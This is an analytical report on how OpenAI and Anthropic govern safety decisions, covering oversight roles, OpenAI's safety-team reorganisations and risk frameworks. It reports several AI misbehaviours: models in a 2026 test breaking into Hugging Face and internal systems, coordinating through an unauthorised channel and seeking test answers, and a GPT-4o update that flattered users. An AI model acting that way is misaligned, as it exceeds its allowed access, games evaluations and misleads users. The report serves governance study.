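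Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, and monitors whether the work has enough resources. The officer has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group. Since the chief executive and the officer decide together, the officer may be able to block a release, but Anthropic doesn't explain what happens if they disagree.

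The officer's independence is also unclear. In the policy, Anthropic doesn't specify who appoints or can dismiss the officer, and it doesn't forbid the officer from running a research or product team. Staff must be able to report a breach to at least one executive who isn't the officer's subordinate, which suggests that some executives might be. A senior officer with a large team would probably get more attention from colleagues, but might also have to judge that team's work. The auditors surveyed by de Zwaan et al. expected people to be less candid about procedures they had helped to create.

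The officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy. The officer also interprets it and receives complaints that the company has broken it. Anthropic limits this concentration of power by requiring the board to approve any changes after consulting the Trust, which is a firmer limit than OpenAI's. If a complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one board member must be among the people who can receive it. The board also gets quarterly updates on all complaints, including those that investigators didn't substantiate.

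Anthropic's rule sends internal feedback to the board, so an employee's written objection should reach the directors even if the chief executive finds it unconvincing. This could be useful because concerns don't always reach senior people. Before the Challenger accident, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center didn't tell senior shuttle managers elsewhere about its launch constraints. But the rule depends on employees being willing to put their doubts in writing, and the directors receive those doubts after the executives have made their decision.

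Anthropic's policy requires that at least 200 employees receive the complete report and that all staff with ordinary security clearance get a version with few redactions. Until July 2026, the policy promised the complete version to all staff with that clearance. Anthropic attributes the change to the sensitivity of some of the information and the company's growth. Two hundred readers is still a large group, and some will know enough to spot a bad argument. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

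### The Trust and the outside reviewers

The Trust gained a more active role in April 2026, when version 3.2 of the policy gave it the right to request an external review of a Risk Report, approve the reviewers, and receive regular briefings (Anthropic, 2026). A review can cover all or part of a report, and Anthropic may keep the results private.

Without such a request, Anthropic has to commission a review only if the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the overall risk. The chief executive, the officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the redactions are that serious. The Trust's power to request a review is therefore most useful for models below the threshold, or when Anthropic has published nearly everything but the Trust doubts the company's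 reasoning.

Anthropic's reviewers would be less independent than the auditors in the Gujarat experiment, because the company selects them, though the Trust must approve its choices. Still, a reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and shouldn't depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers can publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information.

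These rules would exclude some of the reviewers most dependent on Anthropic. But Anthropic doesn't specify who pays for a review, and nobody has to recheck a sample of the reviewers' work. A reviewer hoping for repeat business could still have a reason to be lenient. There may also be few qualified organisations to choose from, and Anthropic describes external review as an experiment without established procedures.

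Anthropic separately commissions an outside check about once a year on whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not on whether its conclusions about risk were right. Haddon-Cave found the same limitation in the audits of the Nimrod team. Anthropic's external reviewers examine the quality of its reasoning, so they could catch errors that the annual check would miss, but only when a review takes place.

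### How early the decision comes

A review can influence a model's design only if it happens early enough. Most of the duties listed for OpenAI's advisory group concern deployments. OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards during development, but the fullest requirements apply once a model reaches, or seems likely to reach, the "Critical" level of dangerous ability.

During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That year OpenAI also found that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that no monitoring was running on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Even a fully independent review before release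 would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these would be safety cases like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company was still working on a framework to put the proposal into practice.

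If OpenAI makes this a firm rule, a formal decision would come earlier, while researchers can still change the training environment or the rewards. It would still matter who challenges the safety cases, since the Nimrod aircraft had one that missed the main dangers. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in older industries, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

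Anthropic's reviews can also come late. Its board and Trust normally receive a Risk Report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. External reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their criticism may therefore affect the next model more than the one they reviewed. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing external reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report.

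But more frequent checks aren't always better. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a full round of tests every three months. Anthropic later found that this led teams to focus on frequent testing at the expense of more thorough tests and better methods, so in 2024 it extended the interval to six months. One round had finished three days late, which Anthropic says let the teams improve their results. This is the company's own account, and longer intervals also make its work easier. Still, it is a rare example from an AI lab of what Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted, since a deadline that was easy to check drew effort away from work that was harder to measure.

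### When a competitor is less careful

Commercial pressure is likely to be strongest when a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. A company can then argue that if it held back its own model, it would lose customers without making the world much safer. This could be true, but a chief executive who wants to launch has a strong incentive to believe it, and may be as unaware of this bias as the advisers in the experiments by Moore and colleagues were of theirs.

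OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company reduce the safeguards it requires if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The framework doesn't reserve this decision for the board.

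At Anthropic, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve a Risk Report if this kind of argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the clearest case in either framework where people outside management must agree before a decision can stand. The rule's weak point is that the chief executive and the officer will usually be the first to judge how much the argument mattered. They could present the model as safe enough in its own right, with the comparison as a minor supporting point, though employees who had read the full report might then object.

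The approval rule, which keeps the chief executive from deciding alone, has become more important since February 2026, when version 3 of the policy dropped a commitment to bring the risk from Anthropic's models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Critics could reply that every company can make the same argument about the others.

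### Money and computing time

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate is responsible for providing resources for the framework. At Anthropic, the officer monitors whether the policy gets enough resources, but the policy doesn't give the officer a separate budget. Neither company guarantees its safety staff a fixed share of money or computing time in these documents, so safety staff may have to compete with product teams for both.

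OpenAI now requires its new monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. According to Constantin, the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The executive who approves this expense also decides when to release the models, an arrangement much like that of the accountable executive in American aviation.

Anthropic tries to protect longer-term work by publishing goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it shares with its board and the Trust. It acknowledges that this work can conflict with immediate commercial priorities and hopes that public goals will act as a "forcing function". This is much weaker than the forcing functions Leape had in mind for hospitals, because the company can miss or change its goals and grades its own progress.

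Anthropic reports that by April 2026 it had met two of the goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. These first steps are reasonable and easy to count, but a better test of the roadmap will be whether the projects make the models harder to steal or misuse.

The table compares the two chains for an ordinary decision, under the published rules.

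| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk? | Staff test the model, and the Safety Advisory Group judges the remaining risk | Internal experts draft a Risk Report |
| Who advises? | Safety Advisory Group | Other employees and usually some outsiders |
| Who decides? | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can overrule them? | The board | No general rule, but the board and the Trust must approve arguments that rely heavily on competitors' risks |
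| Who finds out? | The board committee can demand reports, and staff can request a summary | The board, the Trust and at least 200 employees get the full report |
| Who provides resources? | Chief executive or a delegate | The officer oversees allocation, with no separate budget specified |
| Who approves changes to the policy? | Chief executive or a delegate, after the advisory group's recommendation | The board, after consulting the Trust |

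## OpenAI's safety reorganisations, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's chief executive and its Safety Advisory Group can act only on the risks that the company's safety teams find and report. Since 2023 OpenAI has set up, moved and closed several of these teams, so its history shows what happened to units with different mandates and managers inside one lab. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

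| Unit | Mandate | Leaders | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Finding ways to control AI that is smarter than people | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Policies to prepare OpenAI and society for AGI | Miles Brundage | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Keeping AI safe, trustworthy and in line with human values | Joshua Achiam | OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 |
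| Preparedness | Testing models for catastrophic risks before release | Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, then Dylan Scandinaro | It lost its own head by August 2026, and accounts differ on whether it is still a team |
| Safety Systems | Model alignment, reward systems and preparedness tests | Lilian Weng, Johannes Heidecke, then Saachi Jain | OpenAI placed it under a vice president of research and safety in July 2026 |

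### Two teams for future AI

Superalignment had features that should protect preventive work. One of its leaders, Sutskever, was a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. When OpenAI created the team in 2023, it publicly promised the team 20% of the company's computing resources, according to Lawfare. In theory, a fixed share lets a team work on a problem for years without having to show managers measurable results.

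The team lasted less than a year. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites a Fortune report that the team never got the computing power it was promised. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team almost immediately. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports Leike's complaint that OpenAI had put products before safety culture and processes.

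The Lawfare article concludes that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. The team may also have depended too heavily on two people to carry on without them, but OpenAI could have appointed new leaders and kept its promise of computing power. A public pledge gives a safety team little assurance of resources if the managers who made it can decide not to honour it.

Brundage, who had worked at OpenAI for more than six years, lost much of his mandate as leader of AGI Readiness before the team closed. According to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, his job had once covered safety testing methods and current questions of AI governance, but had narrowed until he worked only on a possible superhuman AI. Meanwhile, OpenAI hired people with government and political experience to run other parts of its policy work. Meyer points out that early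 employees at fast-growing companies often lose responsibilities this way, so the change needn't have been a judgement on safety. Still, colleagues worried about the next product had less reason to go to Brundage once his job was about a more distant future.

When Brundage left in October 2024, OpenAI moved his economic researchers under its new chief economist and spread the rest of his staff among other teams. They may have continued to do useful work, but people outside the company couldn't easily tell whether they were still working on the same questions.

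### Three heads of Preparedness

Preparedness worked closer to the products. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that Mądry, an MIT professor, set it up in late 2023 to test models for "catastrophic risks" before the public could use them. But Meyer reports that staff had just nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, a major model that OpenAI launched in May 2024. That might be long enough to adjust a filter, but it's hardly enough to retrain a large model and test it again. Preparedness had its own head and a clear mandate at the time, but this evidently didn't guarantee OpenAI's testers early access to new models.

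In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry to a job working on AI reasoning, without announcing it publicly. A former senior employee, speaking anonymously, told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If this one person's opinion is right, the unit's influence depended more on Mądry's standing than on its place in the organisation.

Candela took over, with Tejal Patwardhan managing the daily work. He left the post in spring 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team, saying he wanted to build things again after years of management. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, which included capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. The Safety Advisory Group, then led by Sandhini Agarwal, had taken charge of governance.

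OpenAI seems to have left the post empty for much of the next year. Fortune (2025) reported in December that the company was looking for a head of preparedness, at a salary of about $550,000. In February 2026 it hired Scandinaro from Anthropic. By mid-August he no longer had the title and was working on the implications of AI that can improve itself.

None of the three heads held the post for a full year. A new head needs time to learn what the models can do and to win the trust of the researchers building them, so this much turnover could weaken a unit even if its budget and reporting line never changed. Turnover also makes it harder to hold anyone to earlier promises. One former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was never clear what OpenAI had promised or whether anyone had done it.

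Turnover also affected the company's safety oversight. When OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the members included Mądry, Weng, the head of security, the chief scientist and John Schulman, a cofounder who led alignment work. Of these five, only the head of security and the chief scientist were still in similar jobs by April 2025.

### What staff said about their influence

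Several people who left OpenAI have described a loss of influence that wouldn't appear on an organisation chart. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16, and that those who remained were "increasingly marginalized". He also described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. Brundage also complained of tighter limits on what he could publish.

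These complaints are partly about reaching an audience. A safety researcher who can't publish loses one way of putting pressure on managers, and outsiders lose a chance to find mistakes in the work.

People who resign are more likely to be unhappy than those who stay, and they may explain their decision in ways that flatter them. Leike and Schulman also joined Anthropic, a direct competitor. But Brundage had little obvious reason to exaggerate. He showed a draft of his farewell post to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and still encouraged people to work at the company, provided they took seriously how their words and actions shaped its culture. OpenAI had also offered to fund his later research. His account and Kokotajlo's agree on the restrictions, which makes them more likely to have been real, though the two men worked at the same company and may have discussed them.

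There were similar reports in 2026. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* says that staff described frustration and burnout to the Financial Times, and that one source spoke of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company wasn't focused enough. It isn't clear how many employees felt this way, or how many of them worked on safety.

### Safety moves under research

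Mission Alignment was the third team to close. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, reported in February that OpenAI had given its members other roles and made its leader, Achiam, "chief futurist". Unlike in the earlier closures, the leader left after the team closed. According to Gizmodo, Achiam resigned in July, a few days before news came out that Heidecke was leaving too.

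Heidecke had run Safety Systems since 2024. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) lists his responsibilities as model alignment, preparedness tests and rule-based reward systems, which use written rules to help score a model's answers during training. His unit could therefore influence the rewards a model learned from as well as test the finished model.

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. She had been vice president of research and head of alignment, and became vice president of research and safety. WIRED reported that Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. Glaese reports to Chen, according to AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. Jain was therefore two levels below Chen, who runs the research that produces OpenAI's models.

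The practical reason Chen gave in the memo was that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner, which put more demands on safety staff.

Stan notes that the July reorganisation was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. The change therefore can't be treated as a simple switch from an independent unit to an embedded one.

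### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. The newspaper said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its subjects, such as biological and cyber risks, and that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying the company had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. These leaders all reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety", without the word "interim" used in Chen's memo. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for having repeated the claim and said it understood that the only change was that Scandinaro had lost the job of head.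 Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, added OpenAI's denial to an earlier story but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

Both sides agree that different people lead the work on different dangers and that the work continues. Constantin adds that nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether the people doing this work still form a team, and so about how much changed in July.

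OpenAI's statement doesn't give enough detail to settle whether Preparedness was disbanded. If the cyber and biology specialists still share a budget, plan their tests together and combine their findings, Preparedness has lost a manager but still exists. Whatever the company calls the groups, "disbanded" is a fair description if each sits in a different part of the company and little connects them except Jain.

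Some of the disagreement may also be about dates. OpenAI told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work, so parts of the arrangement that the Financial Times described could be more than a year older than the reported closure. But the earlier arrangement divided the work by task, with some people measuring capabilities and others working on mitigations, whereas the 2026 arrangement divides it by type of danger. This lets a biologist follow a biological risk from the first test to the final safeguard, but each leader sees fewer of the dangers.

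### The case for integration

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the restructuring as bringing "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", Calcalist reports. He also said the company needed more robust safeguards because of its technical advances.

This is the access argument from earlier industries. Fast release cycles strengthen it because they leave a separate team less time to get a model changed before launch. Safety staff who work alongside the people training a model could notice that a scoring system rewards cheating and have it fixed the same week. Boeing's experience also suggests that too much separation can do harm, since some of its engineers became reluctant to discuss a design with the people checking it.

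The events leading up to the Hugging Face break-in support part of this case. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team saw warning signs in late May, but that the leaders handling a related security problem in July didn't grasp the significance of those signs. Closer contact between research, safety and security staff might have helped, and so might a clear rule about whom to tell. OpenAI has since promised such a rule, along with clearer rules on who can stop a training run.

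Safety staff may still win some arguments under integration. Glaese came to her new post from alignment research, so she should understand what the safety teams tell her. After the incident, OpenAI also paused some of its training and moved staff to security, safety and alignment, which set back its research considerably. But by then its models had attacked another business and the attack was public. Accepting a damaging delay over a danger that only its own safety staff could see would be stronger evidence of their influence.

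### The case against

Critics make two objections, which are easy to run together.

OpenAI's safety staff now answer to people whose work they may need to stop. If Jain's team wanted another month to investigate a worrying result, that would delay Chen's organisation, which is trying to train models faster. The managers above Jain can also affect her career. AI Datum Point treats this structure as a bigger problem than the number of safety leaders who have left. NASA's safety staff similarly depended on the shuttle programme, and they said little while Columbia was in orbit.

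OpenAI could reply that every reporting line eventually reaches a chief executive who also wants to release models. Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer reports to the chief engineer, and a technical leader may judge safety problems better than a sales executive. But the head of Boeing's product safety organisation also reports to a committee of the board. If Jain also reported to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, that would answer much of the objection while keeping her staff with the researchers.

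The other objection, which Constantin reports, is that no single team now assesses all the risks together. Suppose a model is fairly good at both hacking and AI research. The cyber lead might find that it can't yet attack a well-defended company, and the self-improvement lead that it can't yet run a research project alone. Each result could be reassuring, yet the model might be able to break into a computer cluster and use it to train a better version of itself, a danger neither lead was asked to test for. Walkerton's contaminated water fell into a similar gap between the responsibilities of two ministries.

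Jain is supposed to prevent such gaps, and the Safety Advisory Group also reviews the test results. But Jain is responsible for all of OpenAI's safety teams, while a head of preparedness could work full-time on catastrophic risks. The advisory group also depends on what the teams decide to test, although it can ask for tests that cross the boundaries when it approves threat models. Agarwal, who led the group in 2025, left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

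These objections call for different remedies. A new head of preparedness under Glaese would bring the subjects back together but leave the unit as dependent on research as before. If the three leads reported separately to the board, they would be more independent, but nobody would be any closer to seeing all the risks at once. The first change would be much easier for OpenAI because it would not have to give up any control.

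### What one company's history can show

OpenAI moved its safety teams while much else at the company was changing. By August 2026 its annualised revenue was about $40 billion, more than 66% higher than at the end of 2025, according to Calcalist, and it was preparing for a share sale that could value it at around $1 trillion. It was also training and releasing models faster. Heidecke, Achiam and Agarwal left that summer, as did the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, after less than a year. If OpenAI's models become more or less safe after July, any of these changes could be the reason.

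Departures are especially hard to interpret because they can be both a cause and an effect of reorganisation. A leader who expects to lose influence may resign early, and the company may then close the unit because it has no leader. Obsolete later described OpenAI as "churning through safety leaders", which fits the record, but the turnover could come from poor treatment, exhaustion or better offers elsewhere.

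Chen's reorganisation can't have caused OpenAI's agents to get round their restrictions, because they first did so during training in May, about two months before the reorganisation became public. It wasn't a response to the break-in either, because OpenAI connected its models to Hugging Face only on 20 July. The reported change to Preparedness came after that date and could have been a response to the break-in, but it could equally have been part of the July plan or of the preparations for the share sale.

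The history is better evidence about how long safety units last. Superalignment had a famous leader and a public promise of resources, Preparedness had a written framework, and AGI Readiness had one of the company's longest-serving policy researchers, but none of this kept their leaders or mandates in place for long. An organisation chart from any one month would therefore be a poor guide to who will check OpenAI's next model.

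Someone with access to OpenAI's records could better test both views. If Brockman is right, safety findings should lead to changes in training more often after July 2026 than before. If the critics are right, OpenAI's own testers should begin to report less risk than outside testers who examine the same models. Both could happen, which would mean that OpenAI was acknowledging fewer problems but fixing a larger share of those it acknowledged.

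## Which risks the labs' mandates cover and where their measures act

While OpenAI was reorganizing its safety teams, it also changed the list of risks they had to cover. If mandates matter, removing a risk from the list should change what the company does about it, and a rule about when safeguards are due should change how early the company acts. OpenAI's documents allow a rough check of both predictions, though competition, new laws and more capable models could also explain some of its decisions.

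### Persuasion leaves the list and comes back

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023 (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Under it, staff tracked four dangerous abilities in new models: hacking, persuasion, acting without human direction, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A high score would block a model's release unless safeguards reduced the risk. To track persuasion in GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI tested whether articles and chatbots produced by the model changed people's political opinions.

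In April 2025, OpenAI set five conditions for tracking an ability:

1. Someone can trace a plausible route from the ability to severe harm.
2. Staff can measure the ability with tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. The harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. People couldn't do the same harm, on the same scale or as cheaply, with the tools of 2021.
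5. The harm would be immediate, or nobody could put it right afterwards.

OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't qualify. It cited its definition of severe harm but didn't go through the conditions one by one. An influence campaign can damage an election slowly and without killing anyone, so it doesn't fit the third and fifth conditions well. OpenAI also argued that many of these risks need solutions across society, and it supported laws on tracing where AI-made content comes from. It kept its ban on using its products for political manipulation and continued to investigate misuse.

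The framework has a second list for abilities that don't meet all five conditions but need more research. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons there, partly because nobody can fully study their development without classified information. It left persuasion off this list too, although it said it would keep studying it elsewhere.

Persuasion returned in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation", in the separate framework that OpenAI wrote for regulators.

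| Risk | December 2023 | April 2025 | May 2026, for regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Included, with risk tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research list | Included, but threat models still in development |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | Included, with risk tiers |
| Models improving themselves or escaping control | Tracked as "model autonomy" | Self-improvement tracked, other parts on the research list | Included as "loss of control", with mostly exploratory tiers |
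| Persuasion | Tracked | On neither list | Included as "harmful manipulation", without developed tiers |

The law is the most likely reason for the return. The European Union's code of practice names the same four broad risks as the new framework. The bar for severe harm is also much lower there, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

But when OpenAI added manipulation back to its mandate, it kept monitoring after release as the main safeguard and didn't return to relying on a test before release. It thinks monitoring will often deal with manipulation better than testing a model beforehand. OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm for the other three risks, but its method for manipulation is still at an early stage.

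OpenAI's technical argument has some merit. An influence campaign's success depends on its audience and on how many accounts spread the message, and testers can't easily reproduce either. Monitoring might reveal one customer writing posts for hundreds of fake accounts. But a test before release could show that a new model is much more persuasive than the last one, while the company has time to retrain it or hold back some features. OpenAI had already run tests of roughly this kind.

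Other labs' policies cover different risks. Anthropic's 2024 policy mentioned highly persuasive models but left them out of its commitments because the company thought the ability wasn't well enough understood. Its current policy does have a threshold for automating AI research. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework, alongside those for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. Its addition makes it harder to argue that a manipulation threshold was impossible, though writing a threshold is easier than measuring whether a model has crossed it. The law may also have influenced Google, since the European code had come out two months earlier.

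Competition could also have influenced OpenAI's 2025 decision. In the same document, the company said it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up, and a shorter list means fewer tests. There is no direct evidence that competition affected the decision on persuasion.

### The flattering update

Ten days after publishing the April 2025 framework, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. Within three days, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage and began withdrawing the update.

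In a review published on 2 May 2025, OpenAI traced ChatGPT's flattery to how the model was trained. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. It concluded that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

The update passed the usual checks before release. It did well on automated tests, and users in small trials seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, though its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model. The company gave more weight to the users' reactions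 than to the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory fits this case well. The trials produced numbers, while the testers had only an impression. Like the new reward, the trials roughly measured whether users liked the answers, so they were unlikely to expose a fault that came from pleasing users too much.

A broader Preparedness Framework might not have helped. The 2024 persuasion tests covered political opinions, and the harm from everyday flattery falls far below the threshold of thousands of deaths. The more important gap was in the ordinary launch process, where nobody had the job of measuring flattery or the power to stop a launch because of it.

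Once OpenAI recognised the problem, it planned to address both the missing test and the cause in training. It said it would test for flattery before launches and treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned to let some users try updates early and to change its training methods to discourage flattery.

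Commercial pressure could explain the original decision as well as the mandate does, since a company has an obvious reason to release a version its users prefer. Technical difficulty explains it less well, because researchers had been measuring flattery in language models for several years.

### What the High and Critical ratings require

For the risks OpenAI does track, a model's rating determines when safeguards are due. OpenAI rates a model High for cyberattacks if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit flaws useful to an attacker. It rates a model Critical if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

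A High rating mostly affects release. OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before customers get the model, and must protect the model from theft during development. For cyberattacks, it also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using the model on a large scale inside the company. A Critical rating imposes requirements throughout development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. OpenAI must halt development until it has specified what safeguards are good enough at this level.

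OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has provided for action during training since its first version. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi praised that version for setting one threshold for release and another for further training. Other labs have similar provisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the features that labs' policies share.

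These rules leave a gap because a High-rated model can be dangerous during small-scale tests inside the company, before either the release safeguards or the Critical rules apply. OpenAI had recognized part of this danger in April 2025, when it warned that a model able to get past isolation or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

### The Hugging Face incident

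The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The company reports that the models also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. A model built only for internal research, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out most of the activity. OpenAI had rated Sol High. If it had given the research model the same rating, the rules for a Critical rating would not have applied to either model.

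The models were looking for answers to their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another through an unauthorised channel. Most of the agents already had the required answer but wrongly believed that the grader would want more evidence. The break-in did not raise their scores.

Part of the cause lay in how the models were trained. In its technical report, OpenAI says that training had sometimes rewarded models for going outside the limits of a task. This behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. OpenAI is cautious about how much this explains, but if training did contribute, better barriers alone would not have removed that cause of the break-in.

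OpenAI already had safeguards that would have flagged much of what happened, but used them in customer products. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software around the public version, which were absent from the July tests, cut the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems more than 100-fold.

To find out the most a model can do, testers need a version that rarely refuses, and OpenAI's framework calls for one. This justifies removing the refusals, but it doesn't explain why nobody was watching more closely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training and test run in which models used tools. Outside testers also found unmonitored reinforcement learning runs.

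OpenAI had named this risk two months earlier. Its May framework lists loss of control, including actions by a model that would count as theft if a person did them. But the framework applies to models OpenAI has released, and only in some cases to those it uses internally, so it didn't clearly cover the research model that caused most of the harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover that model either.

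How OpenAI classified the problem also affected its response. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. The security team removed exposed credentials, blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the affected service, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had regained access to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company at first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue and only later recognised that the models' misaligned ways of solving hard tasks had driven it.

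This is close to what the jurisdiction argument predicts. A security team received a security problem and repaired the system, but the reason the models were misbehaving remained. There had been earlier chances to stop them. Staff saw warning signs in late May, and The Next Web reports that an alert in June didn't stop the testing. But poor communication could have caused much of this even if every team had a suitable mandate.

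### Astra and the pauses

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical cyberattack rating for Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, including in training and tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

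OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, while staff used smaller runs to gather evidence about the models' behaviour. That run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. In tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well defended, and built working attacks from them. OpenAI also announced that its safeguards were now good enough for release.

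The Critical rating did lead OpenAI to act during development, but the rule was more flexible than "halt further development" suggests. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but it was still planning the update when Astra reached that level. It drew up the requirements while Astra was in development and halted only the work that failed to meet them. This is defensible, because researchers need to run a model to test its safeguards, and OpenAI gave priority to moving safety work into the more secure environments. But OpenAI was also setting the standard while it had a valuable model that needed to meet it.

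The dates help separate the effect of the rating from that of the break-in. OpenAI restricted its riskiest research runs immediately after the break-in, more than two weeks before the announcement about Astra, so the rating can't have caused those restrictions. OpenAI says the two-week pause had both causes. The clearest sign that the rating mattered is that OpenAI monitored Astra more broadly. For models at least as capable as Sol, it began to require monitoring of reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools, and for Astra it extended this to all use with tools. But Astra was also more capable, so OpenAI might have monitored it more closely even without the rating.

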